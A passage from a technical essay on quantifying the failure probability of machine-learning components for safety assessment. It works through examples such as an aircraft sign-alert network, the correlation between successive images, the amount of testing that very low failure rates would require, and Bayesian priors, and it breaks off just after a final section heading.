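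Two large cells, clear and foggy, are enough to show the principle. Suppose that fog makes up 40% of images at an airport, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points because the assessor has few weather records. The network errs on 1% of clear images, which the assessor knows precisely, and on 10% of foggy ones, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The mean error rate is again 4.6%. If the two uncertain quantities are independent, the variance is

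0.09² × 0.1² + 0.4² × 0.02² + 0.1² × 0.02² = 1.49 × 10⁻⁴

so the standard deviation is about 1.2 percentage points. Slightly more than half of the variance comes from the weather, so photographing more fog would help less than the developer might expect.

The method needs stronger assumptions for real images. Dong and colleagues' demonstration uses points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. Images have so many possible cells that they can test only a sample, and most cells contain no labelled example. In the demonstration, they give an empty cell the label that the model chooses most often there, so a cell that the model consistently gets wrong would appear to have no errors. They also treat the errors in their estimates as independent. If the same weakness affects many cells, this assumption makes the final distribution too narrow, just as separate draws do for the two computers.

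In *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023) estimate an upper limit on a classifier's failure probability directly from its raw scores. They assume that the scores for each class follow a normal distribution and calculate how much of it falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold. In a simulation with 200 test points, 3% of the answers were wrong and the method gave a limit of 7.3%. When they applied it to breast cancer data, the scores for malignant samples passed a test for normality but those for benign samples did not. A safety engineer would use the term "model uncertainty" for this doubt about whether the assumed distribution fits. It matters most for very low failure probabilities, which depend on the far tail of the distribution.

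### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE have developed the uncertainty wrapper, a separate program around a trained model that gives error rates directly. It sorts inputs into groups with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about conditions such as rain, darkness or the size of the sign. The developer runs the model on labelled examples not used to build the tree, and calculates an upper bound on each group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. In use, the wrapper attaches the bound for the input's group to each answer.

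A bound of this kind describes a frequency, so an assessor can weight each group's bound by how often the group occurs and add the results. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for networks that sort blood cells. Suppose a network labels 10,000 cells as lymphocytes with an error bound of 1%, and 50,000 as other cells with a bound of 0.5%. At least 9,900 cells in the first group and at most 250 in the second group should then be lymphocytes, so the sample contains between 9,900 and 10,250 lymphocytes.

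Those bounds apply only to cells like the ones used for calibration. All of Jöckel and colleagues' samples came from healthy donors, while doctors would also use the system to diagnose immune disorders. A wrapper can check whether an input belongs to the intended use, but they did not build that check for this study.

The size of each group also limits how low its bound can be. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) describes a wrapper for traffic-sign recognition with at least 200 examples per group and a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if the model makes no mistakes on 200 examples, the upper bound on its error rate is 3.4%. A bound of 10⁻⁴ would require about 69,000 examples without a mistake in that group alone. With 50 groups, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 5%.

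Runtime uncertainty estimates can also help by catching errors before they cause harm. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, calculate how much this helps for a car that must recognise stop signs. The probability of missing a sign without a warning may be at most 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. The table shows the highest miss-rate bound allowed from testing as they add each consideration.

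| Consideration added | Highest acceptable bound |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of uses are outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 |
| A monitor flags some of the misses | 0.0021 |
| A GPS check detects when the car has left Germany | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

The monitor in the example catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42%, but at this confidence level Kläs and colleagues can assume it catches only 30%. An ensemble could serve as the monitor even if its division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is meaningless, because the calculation uses only the share of misses the monitor catches.

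### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The 0.05% figure for uses outside the intended conditions differs in kind from the others. Kläs and colleagues write that it usually cannot be calculated from test statistics alone, so experts have to estimate it from past data and judgement. Whether that estimate counts as a probability depends on how one defines probability.

For a frequentist, a probability is the proportion of times something happens in a long series of repetitions. A frequentist therefore cannot say that a camera's failure rate has a 5% chance of exceeding 10⁻⁴. In the subjective, or Bayesian, reading, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something given the evidence, so a failure rate can have a distribution, which the assessor updates as data come in. Cima and colleagues use the frequentist reading to discuss confidence intervals and leave the Bayesian one to future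 work.

PSA relies on the subjective reading because it deals with rare events. Suppose that, before the *Reactor Safety Study*, an expert thought only two meltdown frequencies were possible, one in 1,000 reactor-years and one in 20,000, and considered them equally likely. After the 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, the expert should give the lower frequency a probability of 55%. A colleague who started at 90% should end at 92%. The data change both probabilities only slightly, so the two experts still disagree.

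Such a result arguably describes the experts more than the reactor, but a frequentist analysis of the same record could give only a very loose upper limit and would ignore what engineers know about pipes, valves and pumps. For all but the simplest grade of assessment, Drouin and colleagues accept Bayesian updating and structured expert judgement but exclude frequentist methods, because they do not produce a distribution for the simulation to draw from.

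Testers of trained models have far more data than reliability engineers, so they can often estimate an error rate with little help from a prior. They lose this advantage for conditions missing from the data. A Bayesian neural network does not restore it, because its prior describes the network's parameters, and developers usually choose that prior for mathematical convenience. The prior does not express a belief about, for example, how often aircraft will meet an unfamiliar sign.

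### Unknown unknowns

An assessor may deliberately leave out a known hazard, such as earthquakes, for lack of a suitable model, and use a pessimistic estimate to show that it would add little to the risk. Assessors cannot make such an estimate for an event that nobody has thought of. The GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that assessors of nuclear plants may not have identified every event that could start an accident. Drouin and colleagues do not try to quantify such events and rely instead on other protections, such as safety margins.

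Developers use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify, but they must then specify the conditions under which the model is safe. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls this the specification paradox. If developers derive those conditions from the model's training data, anything missing from the data will also be missing from the safety argument. An ensemble offers little protection, because its members learned from the same data and can output only answers from the set they were given.

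Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails in unfamiliar conditions. Their safety calculation counts no reduction in risk from general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because these are so hard to test. It does count the GPS check, whose effect can be measured. Assuming failure in all unfamiliar conditions is safe but makes the safety target hard to meet. The alerting system is allowed to miss a sign on at most 4 in 10,000 flights. If 5 in 10,000 flights met a sign in conditions that nobody had planned for, the system would exceed that limit even if the network never made a mistake in familiar conditions.

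## How does an error rate per image become a failure rate per hour?

The sign detector misses 3% of the images that show a sign, while aviation sets its limits in failures per flight hour. To connect the two, an assessor has to know how many demands, or opportunities to fail, the system faces per hour:

failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand

Delseny and colleagues apply this to a car whose recognition system has an error rate of 10⁻³. They assume that the car must recognise one obstacle a minute in a city, which gives 60 × 10⁻³ = 0.06 failures per hour, or about one every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same model fails 0.001 times per hour, or once every 1,000 hours. These averages are correct even if failures cluster.

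Engineers can also run the conversion backwards to get a requirement for the model. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a road vehicle should fail no more than 10⁻⁸ times per driving hour. At one obstacle a minute, and if every error is dangerous, the model may get about one obstacle in six billion wrong. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, take a formula for this from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for safety-related sensors:

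P > 1 − L/D

P is the probability of a safe output on one demand, L is the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour. For SIL 3, the specification requires P to be above 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. SIL 3 allows an L of up to 10⁻⁷, so this corresponds to a D of four. Counting every image from a camera that takes ten per second as a demand would raise D to 36,000 and lower the permitted error probability per demand to 2.8 × 10⁻¹², which is 9,000 times stricter.

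So the result depends heavily on what counts as a demand. If a demand is a whole approach to a sign, as it should be for the alerting system, the assessor needs a way to convert errors per image into failures per approach.

### From a limit per flight hour to a limit per sign

Pai works through this for the alerting part of a larger system, leaving out the part that can brake the aircraft automatically. Pai starts with the safety objective and works down to requirements for the neural network.

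| Step | Resulting limit |
|---|---|
| A missing alert counts as a minor failure | 10⁻³ per flight hour |
| The average flight lasts four hours | 4 × 10⁻³ per flight |
| The network and the software that confirms its detections get a tenth of this | 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight |
| The aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign |

The other nine tenths are left for the rest of the fault tree. Under an OR gate, the alert can also go wrong if the cockpit warning system or the controller between the network and the cockpit malfunctions, or if hardware fails at random.

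Pai calls the last figure a limit per taxi operation, but it works as a limit per sign because the halving already accounts for two signs per flight. As a check, it can be converted back to an hourly rate: two signs in four hours are 0.5 demands per hour, and 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ failures per flight hour, a tenth of the objective.

### Twelve images for one decision

The confirmation software collects the network's answers to twelve successive images and alerts the crew if at least six of them are detections, in any order. The time available determines the number of images. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, an aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds,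 for collecting images. That is enough for twelve images at about ten per second.

The crew gets no alert if the network misses seven or more of the twelve images. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

P(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images the network misses. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the other five bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows results for several miss probabilities and includes a lower threshold for comparison.

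| Miss probability per image | P(no alert) if six detections are required | P(no alert) if five are required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.19 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

With six detections required, the alert reaches its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a miss probability of about 0.124. Pai accepts a true miss probability up to this value for the network, but sets a stricter limit of 0.1 for the rate measured in testing, which means a recall of at least 90%. The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 allows for the measured rate being lower than the true one by chance. Pai uses half of this gap, 0.012, as the tolerance when calculating the size of the test set.

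These numbers are surprisingly easy to meet. A network that misses one image in ten seems good enough for an alert that is allowed to fail on only one sign in 5,000. The detector from the earlier examples, which misses 3%, would be more than ten thousand times better than required.

Another of Pai's requirements doesn't fit well with these. It limits the share of missed images in a window to 0.187, the mean of the binomial distribution plus one standard deviation. Three misses in a window of twelve images exceed that limit. A network with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would have three or more misses on 11% of approaches, although the crew would still get the alert on nearly all of them. The requirement makes sense as a warning sign for developers, but not as a limit that every window has to meet.

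### What Pai corrects

The example comes from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, a case study led by the Technical University of Munich. They allowed a miss probability of up to 0.19 and required five detections. According to Pai, they calculated the 0.19 limit with a Poisson distribution and acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. A Poisson distribution suits counts of rare events with no fixed maximum, but twelve images can contain at most twelve misses.

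Much of the difference between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the threshold. With five detections required, the binomial formula gives a maximum miss probability of about 0.17. At 0.19, it gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, twice Pai's limit. The lower threshold also makes false alerts more likely, because fewer mistaken detections are enough to trigger one.

Pai also corrects the fault tree. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, as if the system had stopped working. But an alert can be missing while every part is running normally, because the network did not recognise the sign. Pai therefore classes it as a malfunction, alongside the false alert. In this example the correction does not change any numbers, since both kinds of failure are minor. In other systems a malfunction could be more severe than a loss, because a crew that trusts its alert may not look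 out for signs as carefully as one that knows the alert is out of service. Where the severities differ, the correction could change the target by a factor of a hundred.

### When the images fail together

The binomial formula assumes that misses are independent, but twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses the sign in the first image will probably miss it in the second too.

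In the extreme case, all twelve images succeed or fail together. The alert then fails as often as a single image does, with a probability of 0.1 instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Far less dependence is enough to break the limit. Suppose the images succeed or fail together on a fraction w of approaches and are independent on the rest. The total probability is

w × 0.1 + (1 − w) × 5 × 10⁻⁵

and it reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when w is about 0.0015. If this happens at 0.15% of signs, or one in 670, the whole budget is gone.

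In every row of the next table, the network misses 10% of images on average.

| How the misses are distributed | P(no alert) per sign | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 25% |
| All or nothing on 0.15% of approaches, independently on the rest | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| Miss probability of 0.5 on the 1% of approaches with fog, 0.096 on the rest | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | About 20 times |
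| All or nothing on every approach | 0.1 | 500 times |
| Exactly seven misses or none | 0.17 | About 860 times |

In the fog example, the images within each approach are still independent, but they share the same weather, which is enough to exceed the budget twentyfold. The beta-binomial, a standard statistical model for this kind of variation, lets the miss probability differ between approaches. In this model, a correlation of only 0.011 between the misses on two images of the same approach uses up the budget, and a correlation of 0.1 exceeds it fortyfold.

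The last row is the worst case. A network that misses 10% of images makes an average of 1.2 misses per approach. The alert is suppressed most often if these misses come in groups of exactly seven, the smallest number that suppresses it, which would happen on 1.2/7, or 17%, of approaches. Guaranteeing the limit without assuming anything about dependence would require a miss probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per image, about a thousandth of 0.124.

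### Setting a requirement and showing that a system meets it

Pai concedes that the images are not independent, since they come from a continuous film of one scene, but uses the binomial model only to set requirements. To show that the finished system meets those requirements, the developer has to test it on realistic sequences of dependent images and may not use the binomial formula.

This is a good answer for the limit per sign. If a tester records whole approaches and counts how often the crew gets no alert, the count already reflects any dependence between images. Each approach is then a single trial, however many images it contains, so the tester needs far more footage than for a test of single images.

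However, Pai also argues that any network which satisfies the requirements is safe enough, because the requirements meet the safety objective by construction and random misses are the worst behaviour that would still be tolerable. This is not true of the requirement on single images, because a network that misses 10% of images can satisfy it and still exceed the limit per sign by a factor of 500. Conversely, a network that missed every third image would fail the requirement badly, but it would detect the sign in eight images out of twelve and alert the crew every time.

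The figure of 0.1 is therefore best used for planning. It gives developers a rough idea of the network they need before they have one to test, and it shows how the threshold and the length of the window affect the result. Only the count of missed signs is evidence for the fault tree.

### Harmless errors and badly timed ones

Many of the network's errors have no effect on safety. Up to six misses in a window still leave enough detections for an alert, and a miss on an image from 150 metres away does not matter because the system does not need to detect the sign yet. Even if the alert fails, the pilots will usually see the sign themselves. Pai's calculation does not adjust the failure rate for this and counts every unconfirmed sign as a failure. The pilots are already the reason a missing alert is classed as minor, so an assessor who also multiplied the result by the probability that the crew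 is distracted, and relaxed the limit accordingly, would count the pilots' contribution twice.

A very brief run of errors can cause a failure if it comes at the wrong time. Suppose the network is perfect for an hour of taxiing except for 0.7 seconds, when reflected sunlight makes it miss seven images in a row. Its error rate over the hour is 7 in 36,000, or 0.02%. If the glare falls within the critical 1.2 seconds before a sign, the crew gets no alert in time.

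The aircraft's speed matters too. At 15 knots, reacting and braking take only 28 metres, which leaves 57 metres, or more than seven seconds, for detection. The software could then confirm the sign from later images, and the same glare would do no harm. An error rate per image does not show when the errors occur or how fast the aircraft is moving.

False alerts need a separate calculation because they have a different demand rate. The network can miss a sign only where there is one, which happens twice per flight, but it can falsely report one anywhere. Twenty minutes of taxiing contain about 1,000 separate windows of 1.2 seconds. If false alerts had the same limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, the limit per window would be 4 × 10⁻⁷. Pai leaves false detections for future work and admits that the current requirements are too optimistic without them.

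### Predictions instead of detections

This conversion is harder for a model that outputs a quantity, because someone first has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters, considers a system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. Its neural network uses the last 12 seconds of flight data, with five readings a second, to predict how the helicopter's position will change over the next 10 seconds.

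Dalla Corte counts an output as a failure if its error exceeds a safety threshold, and calls the share of such outputs the exceedance rate. In the example, the threshold can be at most 0.2 nautical miles. Dalla Corte derives this limit from the accuracy required of satellite navigation during an approach. It is about 370 metres, several times the width of a runway, so a prediction could be useless for lining up with the runway and still not count as a failure.

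A misleading output from this system would be a major failure. The thesis allows an exceedance rate of up to 5% for major failures, minus a margin for the difference between test results and real use, and 10% for minor failures. Dalla Corte chose these percentages as ambitious but achievable, rather than deriving them from the safety objectives, which differ by a factor of 100 between the two classes, and intends them to work together with monitors and other safeguards.

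As a possible next step, the thesis converts the exceedance rate p into failures per flight hour. If the network produces five outputs a second, it produces N = 18,000 an hour. The result depends on what it takes to cause a failure:

- If one exceedance is enough, the probability of failure in an hour is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.
- If it takes k exceedances in a row, the thesis gives (N/k) × pᵏ.
- If it takes m exceedances within a time window, a binomial formula like Pai's gives the probability for one window, which is then multiplied by N.

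At an exceedance rate of 5%, the network makes 900 such errors an hour on average. If one error were enough to cause a failure, a failure within the hour would be practically certain. If a failure required seven errors in a row, or 1.4 seconds of bad output, the formula gives a failure rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a fifth of the 10⁻⁵ limit for major failures.

That formula is slightly wrong because it divides the hour into separate blocks of k outputs, which leaves out runs that begin in one block and end in the next. Including them gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the limit, so the designer would have to argue that a failure takes eight exceedances in a row.

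The assumption of independence matters much more. If the network makes a new prediction after every reading, two successive predictions share 59 of their 60 readings. Suppose its errors come in runs of ten outputs, each lasting two seconds. The 900 errors per hour then form 90 runs, each long enough to cause a failure, so the true rate is 90 failures per hour instead of about 10⁻⁵. Dalla Corte calls independence a strong assumption, therefore keeps the conversion out of the proposed safety process, and recommends that developers analyse how successive errors are correlated.

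### Stricter objectives

Pai's example has the most lenient numerical objective in aviation. In a report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analyse a hypothetical system whose neural networks use images from three cameras to help steer the aircraft to the centre line of the runway after touchdown. To make the analysis rigorous, they assume the highest assurance level, which has the strictest objective. They trace requirements from aircraft-level hazards down to the networks and connect them through structured safety arguments. They think analysing a model in isolation is not enough for applications like this.

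A calculation with Pai's formula supports them. Suppose that a missing alert were catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and that the network's errors could account for the whole limit. At two signs per four-hour flight, the limit would be 2 × 10⁻⁹ per sign. A network that misses 2.2% of images, or about one in 45, would then meet the limit under the binomial formula. But if all twelve images succeeded or failed together on one approach in eleven million, failures on those approaches alone would reach the limit.

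## How much testing would support a very low failure probability?

To check whether the sign alert meets its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per sign, a developer can record whole approaches and count how often the crew gets no alert. Even zero failures in 100 approaches would be very weak evidence that the alert meets the limit.

If each approach fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n approaches all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system that just misses the target must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test:

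(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05. So np must be at least 3 for 95% confidence, and n tests without a failure support a failure probability below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The alert needs 3/(2 × 10⁻⁴) = 15,000 approaches without a failure, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A single failure weakens the result but does not invalidate the test. The limit rises to 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three, so with one missed alert the developer would need 23,700 approaches. The developer should choose the number of approaches beforehand, because extending the test after every failure gives a bad system several chances to pass.

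The rule also works for failure rates, with hours of operation instead of tests, if the rate is constant.

| Target | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | 15,000 approaches | 7,500 flights |
| SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ per hour | 3 × 10⁵ hours | 34 years |
| SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3 × 10⁸ hours | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure, 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ hours | 340,000 years |

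Testing many copies at once shortens the time needed, but not by enough for the last row. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew its lifetime total of 6 × 10⁷ hours without the failure, the record would support an upper bound of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on the failure rate, which is 50 times the limit.

Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, without deriving either. The SIL 4 figure matches the table, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times the table's and corresponds to the strict end of the SIL 1 range, 10⁻⁶ per hour. They report that even these amounts are hard to accumulate, and conclude that assessors will have to analyse the model itself.

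### The limit for conventional software

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, ten times stricter than the aviation limit. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years. To distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with only a small risk of error either way, testers would have to wait for three failures, or 342 years.

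Faster testing helps only systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated how long the same test would take if a computer could check each input in a tenth of a second. It would still take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 32 years for one that receives an input every hour and 16 months for one that receives an input every day. They doubted that faster testing would help in practice, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, and testers also have to check whether each answer is right.

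Image recognition comes closer to their favourable case. A network with no memory can process recorded images in any order on any number of computers, so at a tenth of a second per image, 1,000 computers would process three billion images in three and a half days. It would be harder to obtain three billion independent, correctly labelled images from real use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit with Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running another t hours without one. The observer must therefore see a billion hours without a failure before giving the program an even chance of completing another billion.

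They considered 10⁻⁹ a reasonable target for a critical aircraft system. Their point was that nobody can demonstrate it by testing.

Developers also remove faults as they find them, and might hope to extrapolate from the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and removing them improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends in six experimental programs to their target and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Retraining a network on images it got wrong probably has diminishing returns too, because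 the common kinds of error turn up first.

### How far driverless cars have got

Cars accumulate experience much faster than aircraft, and the target is easier to meet if the comparison is with human drivers. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well, as reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. This again follows from the rule of three, since 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is about 275 million.

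Measuring the rate takes far more driving than putting a limit on it. To get within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence, a tester needs about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths in the data, which requires 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 400 years. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, accepted the arithmetic but asked why there should be only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, covering that distance would take 14 years.

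The larger fleets now exist. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. If it kept adding about 50 million miles a quarter, its total would have reached roughly 360 million by early December.

The conclusion these miles support depends on how many people died. Waymo's headline statistics combine fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, so they can't be used to determine which row of this table applies. The table treats each fatal crash as one death.

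| Fatal crashes | Upper limit after 271 million miles (deaths per 100 million miles) | Upper limit after 360 million miles | Miles needed to support 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.15 | 711 million |

If Waymo's cars had a single fatal crash, even 360 million miles would be too few to show by this method that they match the 1.09 benchmark, but they would not necessarily be worse than human drivers. One death in 360 million miles is a rate of 0.28 per 100 million, and the upper limit is high only because one death is so little data.

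The evidence on less severe crashes is much better, because there are more of them. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes against an expected 1,026. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. If crashes occur independently, the roughly 64 crashes this implies are enough to put the true rate between 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles with 95% confidence. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human benchmark, which makes a lower death rate plausible. But to estimate a death rate from that figure, an assessor has to assume that serious crashes are about as likely to be fatal as they are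 for human drivers.

Analysts also object to the human benchmark because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, while the figure of 1.09 covers the whole country (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's record does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's claim that it is impossible to drive enough miles before releasing the cars to consumers, because all these miles came after the cars had entered service. Before most of this evidence existed, somebody had to decide that the cars were safe enough to carry passengers.

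### Bounds from learning theory

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the gap between the measured and the true error rate, can be rearranged to give the number of test examples:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With Pai's tolerance (ε = 0.012) and chance of exceeding it (δ = 0.001), the numerator is ln 2,000 = 7.601 and the denominator is 0.000288, so the developer needs 26,393 independent images.

Pai calls this number pessimistic because the inequality has to hold for every possible distribution of errors. It suggests approximating the binomial distribution with a normal one, which would reduce the requirement to about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 0.1. Both calculations require independent images. If the developer therefore takes only one image from each approach, 26,393 images require 26,393 approaches. With only about a third more approaches (34,500) and no missed alerts, the developer could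 instead show at 99.9% confidence that the alert meets its limit per sign, which is the number the fault tree requires.

Hoeffding's inequality becomes far less useful when failures are rare. Showing that a model with no observed failures has a failure probability below 10⁻⁶ requires a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With δ = 0.05, the inequality then requires ln 40/(2 × 10⁻¹²), or about 1.8 × 10¹², examples. The rule of three requires 3 × 10⁶, about 600,000 times fewer.

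The gap arises because the inequality uses the same tolerance for good and bad models. The measured error rate has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n for a model that is wrong half the time, but only 0.001/√n for a model that is wrong once in a million times. Because the inequality covers both, it requires enough data for the model that is wrong half the time. A tester with a fixed model and a separate test set can avoid this requirement by using the binomial distribution directly.

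For bounds based on training data, one way to account for all the models that training could have produced is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. A model with a high VC dimension can fit almost anything, including accidents of the training data. Delseny and colleagues give a bound of roughly this form:

gap ≤ C₁√(VC/n) + C₂√(ln(1/δ)/n)

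Here C₁ and C₂ are constants, and the gap is the difference between the error rates in training and in use. If we ignore the constants and the second term, a deep network with a VC dimension of 10⁵ and a gap of 10⁻⁵ requires n to be about 10⁵/(10⁻⁵)² = 10¹⁵ examples. A camera recording ten images per second would take about three million years to collect them.

That calculation dates from 2021, when Delseny and colleagues noted that researchers had already proved tighter bounds for some cases. PAC-Bayesian bounds, which depend on how far training moves a network's parameters from a distribution chosen beforehand, have given meaningful limits on the error rates of real networks. On easy tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, these limits are around 1% or 2%. This helps to explain why large networks work at all on new data, but 1% is a thousand times larger than 10⁻⁵.

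Better mathematics cannot close that gap without more data or more assumptions. Suppose one in 100,000 images in use is of a certain kind, and the network might misclassify every image of that kind. A dataset of 100,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A bound that relies only on n independent examples must allow for this, so at 95% confidence it cannot go below about 3/n. A separate test set already achieves that limit with much simpler mathematics.

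### Starting with some confidence

The rule of three uses only the test result and leaves out everything else an assessor knows. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock objected that nobody develops a vehicle without taking many precautions first, and that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence developers already have.

A Bayesian assessor expresses that confidence as a prior. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the prior has the same effect as b hours of failure-free operation. After t hours of failure-free testing, the median time to the next failure is b + t. An assessor who wants a median of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 must therefore start with b = 999,000, so almost all of the million hours comes from what the assessor believed before the test.

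A prior distribution also specifies exactly how likely each failure rate is, and the assessor may not hold such detailed beliefs. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence c that the failure rate is no higher than some limit a, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement. Bishop and colleagues' worst-case figures for a protection system come from the same idea.

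To support a target b that is higher than a, the least favourable prior puts all of c exactly at a and the rest just above b. Rates below a would make a failure-free record more likely and so help the claim. Rates far above b would make such a record less likely, and it would soon rule them out. After n failure-free miles, the odds that the rate meets the target are at least

c/(1 − c) × e^((b − a)n)

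For example, the target could be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with a lower rate set at a tenth of that. Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to 95% confidence.

| Initial confidence that the car is ten times safer than the target | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

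Much less driving is needed if initial confidence is strong, but weak initial confidence requires more than the rule of three does. The two methods measure different things, since the figure of 275 million miles doesn't measure how likely the claim is to be true.

The assessor's belief must also concern a stricter limit than the target. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the target but has no opinion about anything stricter, then a equals b, the exponent is zero, and the guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however far the car drives. This is because, in the least favourable case, a car that meets the target is only marginally safer than one that misses it, and test driving cannot reveal the difference.

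For aircraft, this approach makes little difference in practice. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour still needs 8.3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours to be 95% confident that it is at most 10⁻⁹, which is 95,000 years of testing instead of 340,000.

One possible source of the initial confidence is the developer's record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is 92%. But this assumes that the eleventh project is comparable to the first ten. It also counts a project as a success only if its product reached the very low failure rate in question, which nobody could have measured for those products either. Littlewood and Strigini found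 that combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

### Making rare failures common

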